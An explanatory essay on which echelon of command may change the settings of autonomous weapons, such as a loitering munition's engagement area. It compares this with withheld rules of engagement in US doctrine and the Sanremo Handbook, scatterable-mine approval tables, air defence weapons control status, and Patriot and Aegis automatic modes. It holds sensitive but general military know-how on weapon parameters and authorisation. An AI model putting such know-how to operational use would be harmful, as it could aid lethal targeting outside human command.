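# Who may change the settings of an autonomous weapon: permissions by level of command, modelled on withheld rules of engagement

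## What is the question, and what must be known to follow it?

Senior commanders keep some decisions about the use of force for themselves and leave the rest to units in the field. They write down much of this division in documents called rules of engagement. What an autonomous weapon may attack, and where, depends partly on values that someone has entered in its software beforehand, so armed forces must likewise decide who may change those values.

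In an invented case, a battalion has a dozen loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it. The division headquarters, two levels up, has set their software so that they may attack only armoured vehicles, and only inside a square five kilometres on a side. Within those limits, the munitions need nobody's approval for a particular strike. A reconnaissance drone then finds an enemy tank 300 metres beyond the eastern edge of the square. The operator could drag that edge outwards on a screen in a few seconds. May the battalion do so, or must it ask permission first?

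The battalion has good reason to want the tank destroyed, but it may not know why the edge runs where it does, and the operator's screen looks the same whatever the reason. A patrol from a neighbouring battalion may be working on the far side. There may be a village there that nobody has checked for civilians, or the government may have promised an ally to keep such weapons away from a border. There may also be no reason left, because a staff officer picked a round number two days ago and the front has since moved.

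### Echelons and rules of engagement

An echelon is a level in the chain of command. The sizes below, up to the army, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) and describe US ground forces; other countries' formations differ.

| Echelon | Who commands it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 400–1,000 |
| Brigade combat team | Colonel | 4,000–4,700 |
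| Division | Major general | 12,000–16,000 |
| Corps | Lieutenant general | 40,000–100,000 |
| Army | General | 100,000–300,000 |
| Combatant command | General or admiral | No standard size |
| Defence minister | Usually a civilian | All the armed forces |

A combatant command is a US headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in one region of the world or for one function. It answers to the secretary of defense, whom recent US documents call the secretary of war and most other countries would call the defence minister. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported a plan for a twelfth combatant command. The Pentagon was still setting it up in December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps.

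Each echelon contains several units of the echelon below, which is one reason for a higher commander to keep a decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, an infantry brigade has three infantry battalions along with cavalry, artillery, engineer and logistics units of similar rank. The colonel commanding the brigade is therefore more likely than any one battalion commander to know who is on the other side of a boundary, although the battalion is closer to the tank.

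Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority on when, where, against whom and how military units may use force. Much of their actual text is secret. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unclassified model that any nation can use for training and operations. It also distinguishes ROE from two things that a newcomer might confuse with them.

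Rules of engagement (ROE) are distinct from orders and from the law of armed conflict. An order gives a unit its mission, such as holding a road junction until Thursday. ROE assign no missions and give no tactical instructions; they authorise or limit the means. The law of armed conflict, made up of treaty and custom, obliges forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. ROE can never permit what that law forbids, and they often permit less than it allows. Cole and colleagues give the example of governments that accept less collateral damage than the law would allow. The reasons for such limits may have little to do with law. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a handbook chapter for US military lawyers, ROE may rule out certain targets or weapons to influence world opinion or to avoid provoking an opponent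 into a wider fight.

A tank is a military objective on either side of the line, so the battalion may lawfully attack it if it makes the necessary checks for civilians. The order to hold the junction may even be a reason to attack. But a higher commander has chosen to impose a limit that prevents the battalion from doing so.

The form of ROE also affects how they might be written into software. Many of the model rules in the Sanremo Handbook contain the word "SPECIFY", where whoever issues the rule must fill in a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. A completed rule already looks much like an entry in a configuration file. A commander can also keep a permission so that lower commanders must request it, which is called withheld authority. In the US system, withheld authority has tiers reaching up to the president.

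### The weapon, its settings and its software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is essentially the US definition, and *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a study for the US Army War College, starts from it. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

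The battalion's munitions are probably not semi-autonomous, even though a human has told them to attack armoured vehicles. US policy gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that a category as broad as any armoured vehicle may not qualify. The *Rolling text* (2025), a non-binding draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), addresses the point more directly. A weapon still fits the draft's description of such weapons even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed only to work out an instrument whose content and legal status remain open.

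Weapons of this kind already exist. A crew can launch the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air defence systems, and dives when it finds a match, though it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari uses the Harpy to show how the work is divided between people and the weapon. The weapon finds the particular radar, but people have already decided that active hostile radars are military objectives, assembled the library and set how close a match has to be.

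A setting, or parameter, is a value in a weapon's software that shapes what it may do. The square and the vehicle type in the opening case are settings. Deveraux proposes a planning checklist that would include flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The GGE on LAWS draft similarly lists types of target, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out on its own. A setting can also govern what happens after the first choice of target. With the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that Sari's Lieber Institute article also discusses, a user-defined policy determines whether the weapon may go on to a secondary target.

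Changing a setting is different from using the weapon or changing its software. An operator who launches a munition against a tank inside the square is using it within its existing limits. An operator who drags the edge of the square 300 metres east is changing a setting. The program stays the same, but the weapon may now attack in a place where it was not allowed to before. Changing the software alters what the weapon can do, for example by training its recognition program on a type of rocket launcher it could not previously identify.

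The line between settings and software is not always clear. Suppose the battalion wants to add lorries to the list of targets. If the manufacturer trained and tested the munition on lorries and delivered it with that category switched off, switching it on changes a setting. If not, the battalion needs new software, which it can't safely get from an on-screen menu. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update, requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, target sets or operating environments fall outside the earlier approval. So a unit could conceivably change a setting so far that it ends up with a weapon nobody has approved, even if the code stays the same.

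Permission to launch a weapon is also different from permission to change its limits. Deveraux suggests that division or joint task force headquarters could control the release of the most controversial weapons, those that would operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release others. This proposal is about use, so a battalion with full authority to launch its munitions might still have no right to move the square.

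### Judgment exercised beforehand

When a soldier approves each shot, a badly drawn boundary does limited damage because a person still looks at the target before the weapon strikes. Without that approval, more depends on the boundary. Deveraux argues that people remain in control of an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, and that debate has focused too much on the last moments before a strike. "Always in control" may be the wrong phrase for a weapon that could meet something its users did not foresee. But the argument correctly places most of the commander's judgment before launch, when it takes the form of limits on the weapon.

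A small change on a screen can have large consequences. The battalion's square is 5 kilometres on each side, so it covers 25 square kilometres. Moving one edge out by a kilometre adds 5 square kilometres, and moving all four out by a kilometre nearly doubles the area, to 49 square kilometres. If the setting applies to all twelve munitions, a single change affects every strike that any of them might make there.

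Lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgment a commander can complete at that stage. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as Sari reports its position, holds that machines cannot take over the legal determinations and that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation. Tight limits on area, time and target type make such an assessment realistic. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target attaches to a specific object. A user who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets still doesn't know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, and in a weapon that selects its own targets only the weapon can make that check, after launch. Sari's objection seems right as a description of how these weapons work, whether or not their use is lawful. For the right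 to change settings, though, the two positions have much the same consequences. Whoever enlarges the square has to repeat the assessment for the added ground if the Red Cross is right. Even if Sari is right, people still choose the category of target and the confidence required for a match, and the weapon's later checks can be no better than those choices.

The United States has treated a geographic boundary as part of the legal case for a strike. In a 2018 working paper that Deveraux quotes, its delegation to the UN compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground. The comparison depends on the whole area being a military objective, so it could fail if someone extended the area to include neighbouring houses.

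Decisions made beforehand also go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, even inside the original search area, or how responsible the commander who approved the first plan would be if something went wrong. The original limits were not careless, but the situation changed after the launch, and a unit in that position will want to change the settings too.

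Human approval may itself be a setting that someone can switch off. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission on their own, and the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can intervene. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision to engage. The same aircraft can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its owner runs it. If a future version put that choice in a menu, the right to change it would matter more than the right to move any boundary.

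Existing texts place responsibility on people but do not specify which people. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that it operates under a responsible chain of command, but the draft does not specify a level of command. A US defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for lawful use with the human operator and the chain of command, rather than with the software. For the battalion and its tank, this leaves open who may change the settings, since the lieutenant colonel and the division's general both belong to that chain.

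The main question is which settings of an autonomous weapon a higher commander should lock and which should stay open to the unit that uses the weapon. A lower echelon can read a locked setting but cannot make it more permissive. A second question is who may unlock a setting, and on what terms, when the unit cannot wait for an answer or presses for more freedom than it has.

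## How do rules of engagement reserve decisions to higher commanders?

The US armed forces number the permissions a commander may need. Their Standing Rules of Engagement govern US forces on operations abroad and in air and sea defence at home. Commanders adapt these rules to a mission by adding "supplemental measures", and a measure's number shows roughly how senior a commander must be to bring it into effect. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the rules in June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy after a freedom of information request. Officials blacked out most of the measures but left the headings, the procedures and some sample messages, which are enough to show how the system works.

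*Rules of Engagement*, the chapter for US military lawyers, still described the 2005 edition as current in 2020, and the department's covering letter of 2023 mentions no successor. Much of the instruction is secret, so the public might not know about a later revision, and it is uncertain whether the 2005 edition is still current at the end of 2026.

### The American tiers

| Measures | Who may bring them into effect | Usual effect |
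|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The president or the Secretary of Defense | Permit something otherwise closed |
| 100–199 | A combatant commander, unless the Secretary withholds them | Permit something otherwise closed |
| 200 and above | Any subordinate commander, unless a higher one withholds them | Restrict something otherwise open |

The right-hand column follows *Rules of Engagement*. The Department of Defense instruction is less consistent. One of its paragraphs describes every measure from 100 upwards as a way of placing limits, but its sample request for measure 110 is for permission to do something. *Rules of Engagement* therefore seems to describe the middle tier better.

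A few measures are not redacted. Under measure 009, the Secretary may authorise US forces to protect and evacuate selected foreigners while evacuating Americans. Measure 023 lets combatant commanders approve material for psychological operations, and it has a blank for restrictions, so the Secretary can delegate the decision with conditions. Measure 257 belongs to the lowest tier. In one sample message, a combatant commander uses it to keep US forces at least 50 nautical miles from two coasts.

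The tiers are defaults. The Secretary can withhold a measure that combatant commanders normally control, and any commander can withhold measures from subordinates. A lieutenant colonel therefore can't tell from a measure's number alone whether it is still available, and has to check what higher levels have withheld for the operation.

### Blanks to fill in and rules to retain

Drafters using the Sanremo Handbook pick the rules for an operation from a long list, fill in the "SPECIFY" blanks, and then decide which rules to reserve to a higher commander, since the handbook has no fixed tiers.

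The blanks take many kinds of value. In the menu that Cole and colleagues provide, rule 50 B forbids forces from going closer than a specified distance to a specified area. Rule 140 C, on interference with satellite communications, has blanks for scope, intensity and duration. Rule 31 C requires forces to identify a target by a specified number or combination of means from a list of thirteen, which includes thermal imaging, acoustic analysis and the target's behaviour. Rule 30 A permits attacks on hostile forces within a specified area. In the invented case of the battalion and the tank, a staff officer at division could complete rule 30 A with the corners of the five-kilometre square, and rule 31 C with two kinds of sensor that must agree.

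Every set of rules of engagement must include a rule on each of five subjects: individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protecting others, giving warnings and carrying weapons. Drafters must include the rule even if they choose a prohibition. In armed conflict, they must also include rules on military objectives and neutrals.

To withhold a rule, the drafter adds a line stating that a named authority retains it. The rule then stays dormant until that commander gives positive approval, either case by case or for a stated period, area or mission. Units should seek approval by the quickest suitable means, such as a radio call, and confirm it formally afterwards. The handbook's sample order, for an imaginary operation to enforce UN sanctions at sea, shows how this can divide up a single encounter with a suspect ship:

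- Warning shots to make the ship comply are open to the force.
- Disabling fire, which stops a ship without sinking it, needs the commander of the operation.
- Boarding a ship that refuses to cooperate needs the commander of the whole multinational force.

A captain can read all of these rules in advance and train the crew for them, whereas a rule that nobody has authorised doesn't appear on the list.

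### Tightening on the way down

In both systems, subordinate commanders may narrow the rules they receive but never widen them. Cole and colleagues say that commanders who find the rules unclear or insufficient must immediately ask for clarification or a change. Under the Department of Defense instruction, commanders at all levels set rules for their own missions, but those rules must comply with the ones from above.

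American commanders who narrow rules that the Secretary has approved must also notify the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. The instruction gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a unit under tighter rules may be unable to do something the wider plan depends on, and without notice the Secretary would assume that it still can.

According to *Rules of Engagement*, commanders sometimes limit the ability of lower levels to modify or even restrict the rules. A combatant commander might do this, for example, to keep several divisions on identical rules. A subordinate may therefore have less freedom to change the rules than the restrict-only rule allows.

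### What silence means

Unobserved indirect fire is artillery or mortar fire at a place that nobody on the firing side is watching. If an operation's rules do not mention it, US forces may use it wherever it is lawful. *Rules of Engagement* gives this as an example of how a commander can narrow the rules: the combatant commander has not restricted such fire, but the commander of a task force below wants a restriction and adds one to the task force's own rules. The Sanremo Handbook, by Cole and colleagues, instead treats unobserved fire as forbidden until a rule authorises it.

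The Department of Defense instruction calls its standing rules "permissive in nature". Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander, or an approved measure restricts it. The Sanremo handbook, by contrast, calls its approach "restrictive". If the rules don't address an action, commanders must assume they have no authority to take it except in self-defence. The handbook makes some exceptions. Ships and aircraft keep their ordinary freedoms of navigation without a specific rule, and troops may fire at targets they or their observers can see.

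The United States sets a stricter default in its rules for the use of force, which are in the second half of the same instruction. Instead of the permissive default, any weapon or tactic that these rules have not approved needs the Secretary's permission. The rules mainly cover support to civil authorities and routine duties on US territory, where soldiers are most likely to be working among their own country's citizens, but they also cover guarding military bases anywhere.

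When the drafters overlook an action, a permissive default may let a unit take it without any senior commander having considered it, while a restrictive default may leave the unit waiting for permission even though nobody would have objected. Specific restrictions can also seem strange, such as the 2005 instruction's requirement that the Secretary authorise the use of e-mail or web pages for psychological operations.

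For an autonomous weapon, somebody has to choose between the defaults before launch. If the division in the invented case had never set an area, the American default would let the battalion choose any area where attacks were lawful, while the Sanremo default would leave the munitions with nowhere to attack. A written order can leave the default unclear until a later conversation, but a program has to apply one or the other when the area field is empty.

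### How a request travels

One sample message in the Department of Defense instruction is a request to use pepper spray. The commander of a joint task force, a temporary headquarters that combines units from several services, sends it to the head of Joint Forces Command, then a combatant command in Virginia. The commander asks for measure 110, the authority to use riot control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect the task force's people and facilities, and cites a high rate of indiscriminate crime in the area. Copies go to the Secretary, the Chairman, the service chiefs and most of the other combatant commands.

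A commander needs no special permission to use rifles but must ask a four-star officer for permission to use pepper spray. This is probably because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, which makes their use by soldiers abroad legally sensitive. Under the instruction's rules for duties at home, troops may use the pepper spray and CS gas that their units issue, in operations other than war. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper from the US military's joint training staff, advises planners to request non-lethal measures such as riot control agents well ahead, because units often need them early in a mission and they usually take longer to approve and to train for.

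The instruction prints no reply to the pepper spray request, but its procedures show what should happen next:

1. **Request.** The message climbs the chain of command until it reaches someone who can grant it. Commands in between may refuse it, as *Rules of Engagement* warns. Measure 110 is in the middle tier, so the combatant commander can decide unless the Secretary has withheld it.
2. **Authorisation.** An approving commander answers with a numbered message that cites the request. The combatant commander must also notify the Secretary as soon as practicable, although the Secretary's approval was not necessary.
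3. **Implementation.** The task force commander passes the permission down to the units and may tighten it, perhaps by limiting the spray to military police.

The Sanremo Handbook gives a complete example of the messages used to request, authorise and implement rules of engagement. In the example, a force is enforcing sanctions while warships from a country called Bravo harass it and smugglers use Bravo's territorial sea. The operation's commander asks for two new rules. One would permit force, including deadly force, against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and the other would let ships enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. The multinational commander grants the first and refuses the second because of "pending diplomatic action by the UN Secretary General". The operation's commander then sends the result to the ships in a separate implementation message. The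 handbook allows a commander to use this message to add restrictions or to withhold a rule that headquarters has just authorised, so a ship cannot act on the authorisation alone.

The requester has to make most of the case. A Sanremo request must explain why the force needs the rule and what will happen without it. *Rules of Engagement* advises lawyers to be especially careful with requests for top-tier measures, since senior staffs have already considered them at length. It suggests that a request is stronger if the unit has a mission the earlier planners could not have foreseen. This seems a sensible test for unlocking a weapon's settings too. If the division has already considered tanks beyond the eastern edge, the battalion's request adds little unless the front has moved since.

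Commanders can also change permissions as the situation changes. In two other American samples, countries called Purple and Yellow are fighting over a border. The combatant commander first orders US forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. Once the fighting has settled down, a second message cancels the limit and adds an order to watch the forces of a third country, Orange, using "all means short of armed force". The distance limit is much like a geographic boundary in a weapon's software, and a commander can remove it while leaving other measures in force.

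All of this depends on everyone using the same version of the rules. Each Sanremo message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest message. American soldiers often carry a summary on a pocket card, and when the rules change, *Rules of Engagement* suggests printing the new cards in another colour and destroying the old ones. Messages can still contain mistakes. The first paragraph of the Sanremo sample authorisation names rule 20C as authorised when it should name 20D, since 20C was already in force. A program that took its settings from that paragraph would miss the error, which a careful reader would spot from the rest of the message.

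### The exception for self-defence

None of these limits removes a US unit's right to defend itself. Under the Department of Defense instruction, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, which need not be immediate. People at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent. The unit's response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires.

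If the enemy tank outside the square turns its gun on the battalion's soldiers, they may fire back despite any limits the division has placed on offensive action. Those limits still apply if the tank is parked behind a barn and threatens nobody. Whether the same exception should unlock a munition's boundary is a separate question, because the soldiers have other ways to defend themselves.

Authority over self-defence also depends on the level of command. Unit commanders may limit individual self-defence by their own soldiers, for instance by telling them to hold fire until ordered. Only the president or the Secretary may authorise collective self-defence, which is the defence of designated foreign forces or civilians. Once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, US units rely less on self-defence, because they may attack members of that force without waiting for a threatening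 act. The authority to make that declaration is limited, and the passage on who holds it remains secret.

Countries disagree about much of unit self-defence. Cole and colleagues report that some treat it as both a right and a duty, and others only as a right. Some allow higher authority to limit it, some place it outside rules of engagement altogether, and in some the right may not extend to defending another country's citizens. Countries also differ on when self-defence stops and the mission begins, which matters because a unit pursuing an attacker may be doing both.

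The broader the self-defence exception, the less a withheld permission restricts a unit, because a unit that can describe an attack as self-defence does not need to request authority for it. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn, then a US Army colonel, argues that the standing rules have encouraged confusion between self-defence and attack. The rules take ideas from the law on when a state may go to war and apply them to units and individual soldiers, where in Corn's view those ideas have no legal place. Corn adds that years of counter-insurgency then blurred the line between defending a unit and attacking a target. If Corn is right, senior commanders may have kept less control over offensive force than the tiers appear to give them.

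### Several nations, several sets of limits

A multinational force adds another layer, because each country approves the rules for its own troops. Treaties, domestic laws and policies all differ; some countries restrict the use of deadly force to protect property, for example. Joint Staff J7 considers it unlikely that a coalition will agree on one set of rules without national caveats, which are the limits that a country places on its own contingent. Many headquarters therefore keep a matrix. The Sanremo Handbook has a sample for four imaginary countries at sea, part of which looks like this:

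| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend other nations' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With higher permission |
| Fire warning shots | With higher permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use disabling fire | With higher permission | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship that does not comply | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship that resists | No | No | No | Only if the threat is low |

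The multinational commander can't give Nation C's captain permission to fire warning shots, because the limit comes from the captain's own government. If a suspect ship refuses to stop, the commander has to send a ship from Nation D. Cole and colleagues would rather have countries negotiate over their differences than limit everyone to the actions that all of them allow. They also want countries to tell their partners about any differences that remain.

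Under the Department of Defense instruction, US forces serving under a multinational commander follow the multinational force's rules for the mission if the Secretary of Defense orders it, but they keep the American right of self-defence. If the two seem to conflict, the troops refer the question up the US chain of command and follow US rules until they get an answer. When US forces remain under US command and cannot agree on common rules with their partners, they use US rules and tell the partners beforehand. A coalition commander may therefore assign an American unit's tasks while a different authority sets some of its limits.

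### Why commanders keep decisions

The published rules seldom explain why a measure belongs to a particular tier. The Department of Defense instruction gives more explanation for tactical deception, such as misleading an enemy about where an attack will come. Combatant commanders may approve such plans and delegate that power, but some plans must go to the Chairman for review. These include plans that could affect politically sensitive areas, misrepresent US foreign policy, need major resources or national assets, expose a sensitive capability, look like hostile intent, or harm a country that is not the target.

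Several of those tests concern politics. A local action can have effects well beyond the unit that takes it, and the government has to deal with them. Joint Staff J7 gives the example of Libya in 2011, where the president's decision not to send ground troops firmly limited what military planners could do. No commander in the field could have weighed the domestic and diplomatic reasons for that decision, or had the authority to overrule it.

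Escalation is a related worry, because one side's defensive action may look to the other like the start of an attack. The standing rules for space operations explicitly address this danger, stating that US forces should avoid defensive actions that would interfere with another country's ability to detect missile launches. Otherwise, an officer trying to save one satellite might leave a nuclear power unsure whether it was under attack.

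A higher commander may keep a decision even when the unit would use the weapon well. If several units want the same scarce weapon or satellite, none of them is well placed to judge which needs it most. The commander may also want to keep a capability secret, since using it once may show an enemy how to counter it.

The higher level may also know something that the unit does not. When ships were refused permission to enter Bravo's waters, for example, a captain watching smugglers escape could hardly know how far the Secretary General's diplomacy had got. But the captain knows more about the smugglers, so the same argument can also favour leaving the decision to the captain. Joint Staff J7 acknowledges that delegation speeds up decisions but carries some risk, and its paper's remedy is for commanders to explain their intent clearly enough that subordinates can use wider powers well. That remedy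 works for people, but a loitering munition can act on a commander's intent only if somebody turns it into a setting.

Some of the limits on such a weapon would not count as rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement* tells drafters to leave out safety restrictions and tactical control measures (such as phase lines, which coordinate the movement of units on a map), because those belong in other parts of an order. The eastern edge of the battalion's square could be a coordination measure that protects a neighbouring patrol, or a political limit that keeps a promise to an ally. On paper the two would probably appear in different places, and different officers would have the power to change them, but the munition's software could store both as the same line.

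## Which weapons already tie a setting to a level of command?

Armed forces can scatter landmines from trucks, aircraft and artillery shells, and many of these mines destroy themselves after a period chosen beforehand. In the US Army, the period set on the control panel has affected how senior a commander must be to approve the minefield, which makes these mines the closest existing parallel to the battalion's loitering munitions.

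Air defence missiles and nuclear weapons are looser examples of tying a setting to a level of command. An air defence crew has orders about how sure it must be of a target, and it can switch some systems to fire automatically. Crews cannot use many nuclear weapons without a code from a higher headquarters.

### Scatterable mines

The Volcano is a mine dispenser mounted on a truck or a helicopter. It can lay up to 960 mines, and *Warfighter milestone* (Chambers, 2026) gives the size of the resulting barrier as about 120 metres by 1,100 metres. Before laying the mines, the operator sets them to last 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Gator, which is dropped from aircraft, has the same three presets, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (2026). The mines start to blow themselves up after about 80 per cent of the set time, so a 4-hour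 minefield begins to disappear after about 3 hours and 12 minutes.

The US Army's field manual on mine warfare, FM 20-32 (1998), has a table of who may approve such a minefield. The Army has since replaced the manual, and the current wording may differ. Authority starts with the corps commander, who can delegate it one level at a time, down to these limits:

| How the mines arrive | Lifetime | Lowest level that can normally approve them |
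|---|---|---|
| From the ground or by artillery | More than 24 hours | Brigade |
| From the ground or by artillery | 24 hours or less | Battalion |
| From a helicopter | Any | The commander who controls the helicopter |
| From a jet (Gator) | Any | Corps or above, depending on who assigns the aircraft's missions |
| From a portable box, to protect a position | 4 hours, extendable | Company or base commander |

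The Volcano's switch has no setting between 4 and 48 hours, so the 24-hour threshold falls between two positions. A battalion commander with full delegated authority can approve a 4-hour minefield, but a 48-hour minefield with the same mines on the same ground needs the brigade commander's approval.

The rule makes sense because a minefield also stops friendly vehicles, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to obstruct a plan that the battalion knows nothing about. Suppose a battalion lays 48-hour mines across a valley at noon on Monday, and the division wants to send its reserve through the valley on Tuesday afternoon. The first mines won't destroy themselves until about 2:30 a.m. on Wednesday. With the 4-hour setting, the valley would be open again by Monday evening.

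The Modular Pack Mine System is a portable box that holds 21 mines. Soldiers can scatter the mines by remote control, detonate them on command, or restart their 4-hour timer by radio up to three times. Even with every extension, the mines last only about 13 hours, below the 24-hour threshold. The manual allows a company commander to approve this minefield because the commander keeps so much control over it. The required level of command seems to be lower when a commander can quickly undo the decision.

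Duration is only one consideration. For jets and helicopters, the level of approval depends on who controls the aircraft, regardless of the lifetime. The reason may be practical, since a battalion can't send a jet anywhere without asking the headquarters that assigns the jet's missions.

#### What the timer enforces

A device inside each mine enforces its lifetime. On the Volcano, only a rule governs who may choose that lifetime, and the panel accepts a 15-day setting from any operator with access to it. Artillery mines are different because the Army buys separate shells for the 4-hour and 48-hour versions. A brigade can therefore control the setting through the ammunition it issues. If it issues only 4-hour shells, its battalions cannot lay a 48-hour minefield with their guns.

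Approval can also take two steps. According to Army Study Guide's *Scatterable Minefield Request*, an unofficial summary for soldiers, a unit first asks for permission to plan a minefield and later for authority to release the mines. It normally receives that authority after sending a warning message 30 minutes before it acts. The higher commander can therefore approve the plan and still stop it later, for instance if friendly troops have moved into the area.

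National policy adds limits above the corps. The Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an interim landmine policy on 2 December 2025. Combatant commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, and must notify the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. Every activated mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with a back-up that deactivates it if the first mechanism fails. The manual's table would therefore apply only after a combatant commander had approved the use of mines.

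The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) had almost the same rules as the interim policy. Between the two policies, the Biden administration restricted anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea. The interim policy has no express geographic limits, so commanders write any they need into the rules of engagement for each operation. A general can rewrite those rules overnight. The 30-day limit is much harder for a commander to change because a mine cannot be set to last longer than its longest preset, which is 15 days for a Gator mine.

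The interim policy was due to last only until the secretary signed a new one after a 90-day review, and it is unclear whether that has happened. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch cited images of Gator anti-vehicle mines close to Iranian villages in March 2026 and asked what criteria now govern decisions to use such mines. CBS News reported that US Central Command declined to comment on whether it had used them. If it had, the interim policy would have required approval from the command's four-star commander, but outsiders cannot check whether the commander gave it. The timer does not fully protect the villagers either, because these mines do not always detonate themselves as intended, according to The War Zone.

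The mine dispenser is becoming autonomous. In May 2026, at Camp Grayling in Michigan, US soldiers fired a Volcano remotely for the first time. The system laid two minefields in separate areas at the same time, without human intervention. Chambers reports that it also enters the exact coordinates of its obstacles in the commanders' shared map. This automates a report soldiers would otherwise have to send, and would let a brigade see immediately where a battalion had laid mines. The same software could, in principle, block any lifetime over 24 hours until brigade approved it. Chambers describes no such lock, but adding one would turn the old table into a permission system with very little change.

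### Orders to an air defence unit

Weapons control status is an air defence order that says how sure a unit must be of a target before it fires. It has three levels:

- **Free:** the unit may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.
- **Tight:** the unit may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile.
- **Hold:** the unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

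A crew may shoot at an unidentified aircraft under "free", but has to wait for better information under "tight". The higher commander changes only how much doubt the crew may accept, not the weapon or the list of enemies. The restrict-only rule usually applies here too, so subordinates may tighten the status but not loosen it. Some writers have proposed giving autonomous weapons a similar order.

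According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, one officer, the area air defence commander, integrates all the air and missile defences across a theatre of war and writes the plan that contains detailed procedures for weapons control and engagement. The same officer gives guidance on combat identification, which has three levels. The first is to establish whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, the second is to identify the type of aircraft or missile, and the third is to try to work out its intent.

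Identification and engagement need separate authorities, which different people can hold. A commander with identification authority may label an unknown radar track as hostile, while one with engagement authority may decide to shoot at it. For example, a control centre that can see the flight plans of friendly aircraft might keep the authority to label tracks and let a missile battery decide when to fire at those labelled hostile. Commanders usually delegate the authority to engage ballistic missiles far down the chain of command, because the missiles may arrive within a few minutes.

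The Air Force publication also warns against keeping too much authority at the top. Overly restrictive rules can accustom airmen to more and more oversight, until they wait for approval when they should act. That seems a real drawback, though hard to measure, and it has to be weighed against the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

Weapons control statuses rely mostly on soldiers obeying a rule. A soldier with a shoulder-fired Stinger missile can pull the trigger under "weapons hold" just as easily as under "weapons free". U.S. Air Force doctrine also preserves the right of self-defence under every status.

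### Automatic fire: Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends an area against ballistic missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies and displays them as icons. According to MIT Technology Review, the system exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator has to order the shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

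A tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or captain, supervises the battery's console and can change the mode, under orders from the battalion and higher headquarters. Those orders also determine whether the battery must ask the battalion before each engagement (centralised control) or may fire without asking, with the battalion intervening only to prevent a mistake (decentralised control). A battery that loses contact continues by itself under its last instructions.

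Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, offers finer control. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a ship's crew writes "doctrine statements", which set how the system treats objects with a certain speed, height, direction or position. The crew can pair a statement with different degrees of automation. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires without further human action at anything that matches the statement. The captain approves the statements and the use of that mode, and a key-operated switch can prevent the ship from firing at all.

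The permission to turn on automatic fire therefore belongs to the ship, and an admiral ashore has no part in each decision, because there is no time to ask. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away, travelling at twice the speed of sound, hits the ship in less than 40 seconds, before a request could reach a fleet headquarters and be answered. But the crew can write its doctrine statements days in advance, which gives a higher commander plenty of time to read them.

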